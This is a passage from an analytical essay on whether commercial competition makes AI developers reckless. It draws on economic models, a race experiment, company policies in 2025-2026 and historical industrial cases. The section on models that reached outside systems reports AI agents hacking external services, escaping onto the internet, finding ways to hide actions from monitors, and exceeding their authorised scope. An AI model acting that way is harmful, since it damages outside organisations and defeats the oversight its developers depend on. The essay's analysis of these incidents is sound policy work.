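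Two profit-seeking companies could restrain each other without a regulator, but only if a disaster would hurt the companies themselves. A cyberattack that cost other people $500 billion but left both companies' profits intact would give them no reason to slow down.

The companies must also be able to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and releasing it, during which the rival doesn't know about it. With the same numbers, a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, their formulas give a value of 0.400 for pacing, 0.345 for open racing, and 0.417 for racing in secret against a rival that never finds out. A long enough delay therefore makes secret racing more attractive than pacing, and the companies cannot sustain restraint. A disaster rate above 1 would sustain pacing however long the delay.

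*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes instead that a company that stops can never restart. If each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, and each trusts the other to be rational, both stop by a definite point. If the news arrives too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain. A company that thinks its rival will never stop also has little reason to stop first. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better, because each company loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. An agency that detected violations slowly might therefore fail to stop a race even if it eventually caught every offender.

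### How much of the speed comes from competition

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition adds to the risk. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide what share of their compute to use for making AI more capable. The first to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

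Racing developers spend 50% of their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profit would cut this share to 0.06%. They would then finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger for a developer to accept the delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in the total danger is enough, because delay costs only the interest on later profits. A racing developer has only a third of the industry at stake, so it counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. The fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about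 8.3.

Racing adds risk because the prize depends on speed and because each developer ignores some of the danger it creates. These two causes multiply each other, so the share of the extra risk due to the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer first counted all the danger it created, the chance would fall to 33%, and the prize would account for only 39% of the gap. The average of these two shares is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%.

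These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then adjusts the importance of arriving early until that share is an equilibrium in the model. The strong effect of competition therefore follows partly from his assumption. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value for the importance of arriving early makes a 50% share an equilibrium.

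The results for one developer acting alone are more useful for judging voluntary restraint. If one developer limits its research to the common rule's 0.06% of compute, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule would bring.

Gan also finds that developers would slow to the common rule's pace if they all published every finding immediately, because nobody could get ahead. He notes that real developers would publish late or keep some work private, and that foreign rivals could read the findings. Publication could also help people who want to misuse AI, a danger he does not model.

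### Why the models disagree about the number of competitors

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Much of the apparent contradiction with Polborn comes from one assumption about how developers share the danger. Gan assumes that each of *N* developers creates 1/*N* of the danger. As the number of developers grows, each one's own speed matters less to its survival, so it has less reason to slow down. In Polborn's model, a player with looser restrictions than everyone else bears all of the added risk, however many rivals it has.

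Gan also tries a version in which each developer's contribution to the danger stays the same as others enter. The pressure from the prize then follows Polborn's formula, with *π* as the value of the prize compared with what a surviving loser keeps. Gan sets *π* at 3, so the pressure peaks at three developers and falls with more.

In Gan's examples, total risk still rises with the number of developers because each developer is a separate source of danger. In Polborn's model, an additional developer creates no danger unless it is less careful than the rest. Polborn's assumption may fit misuse, since a criminal can choose the AI model with the weakest safeguards. Gan's assumption may fit accidents in training or testing, which could happen at any developer.

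Polborn's result also assumes that the most eager player stays the same as others join. Twenty developers are more likely than two to include one willing to risk almost anything to win. If they do, the whole field may become more reckless even though the average developer has less reason to be.

Both models imply that one developer would take less risk than two, but they don't establish whether two would be safer than five. Merging AI companies or breaking them up is therefore an uncertain way to reduce danger.

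### What happened in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played an AI race game in pairs, as rival technology companies. The game is related to the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), where careful developers pay for safety and move more slowly.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in every round. The game could end after the fifth round or any later one, with a 20% chance each time. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. A winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the fraction of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or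 90%, depending on the group.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group, although the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90%. They also found no significant effect of people's general willingness to gamble on their choices, though they had predicted one.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In the kind of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

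The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and excluding each player's first-round choice made it non-significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

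The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, but the researchers added this group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of those in the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, the researchers found no significant differences between the groups.

The experiment can't show that competition causes recklessness, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group who played alone. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the argument about AI concerns harm to other people. The rules also rewarded being slightly ahead. Over nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe, a player facing the 90% maximum would earn 59 units by always choosing Safe, about 99 on average by choosing Unsafe once, and about 12 by always choosing Unsafe. Real developers don't know how small a risk will put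 them ahead.

### When rivals cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield list five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. The earlier payoff table, with the fine for rushing alone, can show the effect of each condition. In that table, a company should wait only if it is more than 75% sure its rival will wait too.

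| Condition | Meaning | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to cooperate | Confidence that the rival will wait rises above 75% |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot from cooperating | Both waiting earns each company $12 billion, not $10 billion |
| Low exposure | A company that cooperates alone loses little | Waiting alone earns $5 billion, not $3 billion |
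| Low advantage | A company that cheats alone gains little | Rushing alone earns $7 billion, not $9 billion |
| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if neither cooperates | Both rushing earns each company $4 billion, not $6 billion |

Any one of the four payoff changes lowers the required confidence from 75% to 50%. An agency could increase trust by inspecting both companies and reduce the advantage of cheating by imposing a larger fine. With a large enough fine, a company could safely wait even if it had considerable doubts about its rival.

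Cooperation between companies solves only the problem that competition adds. The companies in the example want an agreement because each rushed model costs both of them $2 billion. If accidents hurt only outsiders, the companies would not bear that cost, and each would earn $10 billion whether both rushed or both waited. They would then have no reason to agree to wait, however much they harmed everyone else.

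## What AI companies have done under commercial pressure

The economic models predict that developers will take some precautions, but fewer than society would choose, and fewer still when a rival is close behind. So neither a two-week delay nor the release of a faulty AI model would show whether the argument is right. The most informative decisions are those where caution would clearly have hurt the company's business.

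### The launch of Bing Chat

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI model, to its first public users on 7 February 2023. ChatGPT had come out about ten weeks earlier, and Google had announced its own chatbot the day before. Users soon found that long conversations could lead Bing Chat to threaten them or say it loved them. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

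Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was open about the rivalry with Google, telling The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Microsoft also said it launched when it did because it could improve such a product only by letting people use it. Choi and colleagues' model supports this reasoning when a company can undo a release cheaply, and Microsoft did fix the worst of the problem within days. The case is good evidence of haste, but the stakes were low, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how much longer it would have tested if Google had been a year behind.

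In 2025, several companies tested their new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues recorded that the companies released them with extra safeguards. A purely selfish developer might not have paid for these safeguards, since they would mostly benefit other people. But the companies still released the models without knowing whether they were dangerous.

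### Safety pledges that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the capabilities the company regards as dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to make it only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

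OpenAI reasons that holding back a model protects few people if another developer's model already exposes them to the same danger. This is plausible for misuse, since a criminal can use the less protected model. It is much weaker for accidents, because each additional dangerous model could cause its own accident. If every developer adopted the same clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry. The clause proves only that OpenAI planned for competitive pressure, not that it gave in to it.

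OpenAI has since moved toward stricter rules. It began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November it said it now asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that this slows its releases, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. Its revenue had grown about twelvefold in the previous year, so it also had a lot to lose by stopping.

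Anthropic's argument has some merit but may be overstated, since in Gan's model one developer's restraint reduces the danger considerably even though its rivals keep racing. A promise that applies only when a company has a comfortable lead is also weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. However, a company could have published the same policy either because it wanted more profit or because it had sincerely lost faith in pausing unilaterally.

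### Models that reached outside systems

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

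None of these models had reached customers when the incidents happened, so a rushed launch cannot directly explain the incidents. One alternative to the profit explanation, associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is engineering error. Both companies described faulty configurations, which supports this explanation, and neither wanted its models to attack strangers.

Companies decide how much to spend on preventing errors. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring every training run and test in which models could use tools, and had concentrated on the ones it thought most dangerous. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. A company in a race can save that money by monitoring fewer runs, and it has too little incentive to monitor more if outsiders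 suffer most of the damage from a breakout.

Another possibility is that OpenAI misjudged which runs were dangerous. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether its security staff had asked for wider monitoring before July and, if so, why managers refused.

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published in October.

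### Restricted releases and pauses

The clearest evidence against the incentive argument comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted the maintainers of important software to fix those flaws before criminals had similar tools. Anthropic gave up sales to many customers to reduce harm that would have fallen mostly on people outside the company, which is the kind of sacrifice the incentive argument predicts companies will be reluctant to make.

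It is harder to say how large the sacrifice was, because the selected organisations could still become paying customers, the restriction attracted a lot of publicity, and rivals had less opportunity to study the model. Anthropic has since gone further and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a site that reposts other people's work.

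OpenAI and Anthropic have also interrupted training. The interruptions involved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards it for success.

| Developer and period | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run, until 28 August | To improve monitoring and containment after the Hugging Face attack and signs that its next model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking |
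| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models, for 11 days | To repair its defences after a research model reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | To improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended |

OpenAI said the summer's security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller training runs continued, however, and Astra's release was not delayed for long. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model had met its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, with safeguards meant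 to block advanced hacking requests.

OpenAI ended its September pause in training after setting teams of agents to attack its own defences. They found previously unknown flaws, and some agents escaped onto the live internet. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws and had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

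During the September pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving it was a commercial sacrifice, because OpenAI needs impressive models to keep its investors hopeful. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have been protecting its customers and itself as much as the public. It kept launching other products, including GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, which is listed on its *Safety* page. It still raised money that month at a much higher valuation than in March.

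Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that had embarrassed it and could have led to lawsuits or new laws, so a selfish company would also have paused. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by self-interest, because Amodei says no incident prompted it, as La Nación reported in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. He announced the delay on 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when a fall in the share price could have cost him and the other founders billions of dollars.

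Smaller experiments have continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic also now bars a newly trained frontier model from helping with research on its successors, other than safety research, for the first 14 days. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the security work is unsatisfactory in January. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November, so they can't tell how much time it gave up.

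### Calls for everyone to slow down

Amodei first called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, and Altman soon agreed, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Google nonetheless released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

Amodei and Altman have publicly supported a slowdown, but such support requires little of their companies. Anthropic later agreed, in October, to give METR's staff access to its offices and internal systems similar to an employee's, but it kept its model designs secret. OpenAI had tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood Research, but METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. A Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes both arrangements.

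ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn. They had warned colleagues about new model designs that could make AI more capable but harder to understand or control. OpenAI suspected them of discussing its designs with an outside safety researcher. It said it fired them for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising concerns. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and they accuse the company of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety.

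Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the firings were fair without knowing what the researchers disclosed. The dispute reveals a conflict between profit and oversight. A new design may determine which company wins the race, so a company has a strong commercial reason to hide it. But outside experts may need to see the design to judge whether people will still be able to monitor the model.

Hours after Amodei announced the pretraining delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on common limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. They said OpenAI's pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Common standards would remove that disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026),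 they did not say who would enforce the limits.

One would expect this from a company that would wait if it could be sure its rivals would too, but also from an established company that wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, alleged the second motive in criticizing Amodei's proposals. The two motives would lead to different rules. A company that just wanted assurance would be satisfied with limits that applied only to the largest developers.

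In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, and that this encourages others to race. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't.

### What 272 experts said about competition

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

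One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for economic or strategic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies added no new precautions. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, the highest of any risk, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. If governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimated chance fell to about 7%. This was one of the largest reductions for any risk, so the experts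 seem to have thought that competition was dangerous but fairly easy to restrain. The estimate may also have fallen further because it started higher.

The experts also judged the public and AI users most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for preventing them. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a moral hazard, in which those who control a risk do not bear most of the harm.

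These percentages are opinions and may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each expert rated only risks in their own field. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with good forecasting records do. When the experts each picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition was not in the top five. They may also have imagined very different "practical efforts", since the researchers deliberately kept that description short. But the survey ended before the incidents of 2026, which could have made the same experts more worried.

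The survey does little to show whether profit is the problem, because its definition of competition includes races between states. An expert who feared only an arms race between the United States and China could have given competition the same rating as one who feared only pressure from the stock market.

### Telling profit from other motives

Companies might also hurry because they believe in their mission. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But someone who thinks his own company is the most careful will want it to stay in front, which is also profitable. The two motives lead to different behavior when an equally careful rival takes the lead, because a company that cared only about safety could let the rival go ahead, while one that cared about profit would try to catch up.

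Amodei has said that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" for that reason. But six weeks is only a small part of the lead over China. An American company that worried only about China could accept a delay of that length, especially if its American rivals delayed too. If it refused even then, commercial rivalry would be a more likely reason than national rivalry.

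Honest disagreement about risk is the hardest explanation to rule out. In the earlier example, releasing a model early benefited society only if the chance of an accident was below 0.6%. An executive who put the chance at 0.1% would release the model in good faith, while one who released it despite putting the chance at 2% would knowingly endanger other people for money. One could tell these cases apart by comparing each company's private and public statements and checking whether its risk estimates fall as a launch date approaches.

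Even a sincere belief that AI risk is low can have a commercial cause. People who think AI is very dangerous are less likely to join a frontier developer and more likely to resign from one, as Coxon did. The leaders who remain may honestly think the risk is low, partly because those who disagreed left or never joined. If so, fining them for bad intentions would not address how the industry selects its leaders.

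The best evidence would come from many releases rather than a few famous ones. Researchers would need to know how long each company planned to test every model and how long it actually did. If companies tested for less time than planned whenever a rival made a surprise launch, competition would be the likely cause. If they did so only after Chinese launches, national rivalry would explain it better. Engineering errors should have little connection with either kind of launch, unless staff made more of them when rushing to meet a deadline. Requests for more safety staff or computing power, and managers' reasons for refusing them, would also be useful evidence.

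Companies hold nearly all of these records. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could read some of them, but METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that evaluators may not be free to publish what they find.

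## Earlier industries in which profit and safety conflicted

Courts, legislatures and historians have obtained internal records, including emails and test results, from some older industries. AI companies still keep such records private. Leaded petrol, the Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX and the mortgage securities of the 2000s are well-known cases in which companies were accused of putting profit before safety. In boiler insurance and American nuclear power, by contrast, companies protected people because doing so was profitable.

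### Leaded petrol

On 9 December 1921, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Ohio found that tetraethyl lead made an engine quieter and more powerful. The company rushed the new fuel to market although the health risks of lead were known, according to a historian writing in The Conversation. General Motors and its partner Standard Oil profited and drivers got better engines, while everyone who breathed the exhaust bore the risk.

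The first victims of leaded petrol were refinery workers. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that five men died of lead poisoning at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey in 1924, and that most of those affected had convulsions. Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, gives a wider count of at least 17 dead and hundreds poisoned. In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that leaded petrol would poison the public too, but so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it before the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his speech, in which he asked whether the government would follow scientific advice or let commercial interests put profit first.

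The US Public Health Service held a conference on leaded gasoline on 20 May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales while a committee investigated. After studying drivers and garage workers for a few months, the committee found no good reason for a ban. It recommended further research, but the government left most of that to the industry, and sales resumed in 1926. In *A 'gift of God'?*, the historians Rosner and Markowitz (1985) say that public health officials and scientists came under pressure to play down the danger to protect the oil and car industries. Kovarik's *Ethyl lead gas history* adds that executives falsely claimed there was no alternative to lead, and that the industry paid for the work of scientists who supported it.

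The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol on 23 February 1972, almost 47 years after the conference. Even then, the official who drafted it had trouble finding scientists who would support it publicly, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The EPA could go ahead because it read the Clean Air Act as allowing precautions without irrefutable proof of harm. Carmakers also came to want unleaded petrol, because lead ruins catalytic converters, which most new American cars had from 1975 to clean their exhaust.

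Other countries took longer. In 2002, drivers in 117 countries could still buy leaded petrol, and in July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for road use, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reports UNEP's estimate that the worldwide phase-out prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

Of these cases, leaded petrol best fits the premise that developers do not pay for the harm they cause. No parent could prove that a particular company's fuel had damaged their child's brain, so the companies never paid for most of the damage. Competition explains little of this case, because General Motors and Standard Oil jointly owned the company that sold the additive, and it had patents to keep rivals out.

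### The Ford Pinto

Ford began selling the Pinto, a small, cheap car, in 1970 to compete with imports. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote in 1980 that Ford's critics accused it of rushing the design to keep the price under $2,000 and the weight under 2,000 pounds. Ford gained sales and buyers saved money, but the people in the car bore the risk of fire.

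The most famous evidence against Ford is a 1973 memo that compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the benefit. Its arithmetic was as follows:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of changing the vehicles | 12.5 million cars and light trucks × $11 | $137.5 million |
| Deaths prevented | 180 × $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 × $67,000 | $12.06 million |
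| Vehicle fires prevented | 2,100 × $700 | $1.47 million |
| Total benefit | | $49.53 million |

*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, corrects the usual story that Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto. According to the legal blog Overlawyered's summary of his findings, the memo behind that story was about American cars in general, not Pintos or Fords specifically. It dealt with fuel leaks after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and Ford wrote it to argue against a proposed federal standard. The $200,000 it assigned to each death was based on the regulator's estimate of what a death costs society, and was not a forecast of what Ford would have to pay in court.

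The memo includes the full harm to others and compares it with the cost of prevention, so it does not show a company ignoring that harm. Its weakness is the low value it puts on a life. With the other figures unchanged, the benefit exceeds the cost if a life is worth more than about $689,000, or roughly $5 million in today's money. American transport regulators now use a value of more than $13 million.

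A California trial produced better evidence against Ford. The jury heard that changes costing about $15 a car would have made the Pinto's fuel tank much safer in a rear collision. In 1978 it awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Federal regulators first proposed a rear-collision test in 1969, but it did not apply until the 1977 models. Ford recalled the Pinto in June 1978, after a magazine exposé and a federal investigation.

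Six more people died in Pinto fires before the repair parts were available, according to the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group. Three of them were young women in Indiana, where prosecutors brought criminal charges against Ford. A jury acquitted the company in March 1980. Schwartz concluded that the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars of its time, although it did somewhat worse in rear collisions that caused fires. The case is therefore much weaker evidence of corporate recklessness than its fame suggests.

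### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after receiving about 600,000 pages of records. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* reports that Boeing managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms to remind employees of the schedule.

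The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

Boeing did not tell pilots that MCAS existed. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing did not report the test result to the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),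 and was not required to.

The FAA also let some Boeing employees check the company's designs on its behalf. In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, but did not tell the FAA. Both problems contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, which killed 157. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. Congress tightened the certification rules in December 2020.

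In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA. Only $243.6 million was a fine, while $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to the families of the crash victims. The Justice Department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance. In January 2024, two days before that period ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the department later found that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department made a new agreement without a guilty plea, and the judge reluctantly dismissed the case that November.

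The fine was small, but the crashes and the grounding cost Boeing billions of dollars, as the journalist Alan Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*. A second sensor and an honest training manual would have cost far less. Boeing's shareholders would have been better off with a safer aircraft, so harm to outsiders cannot fully explain the company's decisions. It seems more likely that managers under pressure from a rival persuaded themselves that the risk was small. The prospect of large losses does little to deter managers who do not expect an accident.

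### Mortgage securities and their ratings

Before 2008, American banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors the right to receive the repayments. Most investors could not judge the loans and relied on ratings from Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. The best rating, AAA, was supposed to mean an expected loss of less than 0.05%. The banks paid for the ratings, and a bank that disliked one rating company's standards could hire another.

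Levin (2010) presented the results of a Senate investigation into this arrangement in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*. From 2002 to 2007, the three companies' combined annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion to more than $6 billion, mostly from rating complex securities. By 2010, the raters had downgraded to junk status 93% of the AAA securities backed by high-risk "subprime" mortgages issued in 2006, and 91% of those issued in 2007. Investors, pension funds and homeowners bore much of the loss, and taxpayers paid for the bank rescues.

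Some people at the rating companies knew their methods were out of date. In July 2006, S&P adopted a model that predicted many more defaults on high-risk mortgages, but it did not use the model to retest securities it had already rated. One S&P analyst complained in an email that staff had to "massage" mortgage figures "to preserve market share". When asked about one deal, a banker replied "IBG-YBG" ("I'll be gone, you'll be gone"), meaning that both of them would have collected their pay and left before the security failed.

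The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded that the 2008 crisis could not have happened without the rating companies. Four of the ten commissioners dissented from the report, as Rusch notes, and one of them blamed government housing policy instead. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 did little to change who paid for ratings, according to Insurance Journal (2011). The Center for Public Integrity (2014) reported that the industry had still avoided reform.

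The banks acted out of misplaced confidence as well as greed. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, which had put together many of the worst securities, suffered some of the greatest losses because they trusted their own models and kept the parts they thought safest. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission criticised the view, common before the crash, that firms' instinct for self-preservation would protect them from fatal risks. Some people similarly argue that no AI developer would build a machine that might kill its maker.

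The case is a warning about who should test AI models. An outside evaluator is of little use if the developer can replace it with a more lenient one. Even an evaluator that takes no fee may soften its criticism if it depends on the developer for access.

### Boiler insurers

Steam boilers powered much of the nineteenth-century economy, and they often exploded. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* burst on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. The next year, Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. British engineers had started similar schemes in the 1850s.

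The company insured a boiler only if its inspectors could examine it regularly. Each explosion cost the company money, so it gained by finding cracks and corrosion early. If an owner refused to make repairs, it could raise the price or cancel the policy. It also learned from every boiler it inspected, whereas a factory owner might see only one or two. It spent much of its premium income on inspections rather than claims.

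Insurance did not solve the whole problem because owners could choose not to buy it. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state then wrote detailed rules for building boilers, and in 1914 American engineers agreed on a national code that many states made compulsory. The rules were much easier to write because private inspectors had by then spent almost 50 years working out what made a boiler safe.

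### The nuclear operators' inspection body

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it frightened the public and threatened every company that owned a nuclear plant. A presidential commission criticised the industry's attitude to safety, and in December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

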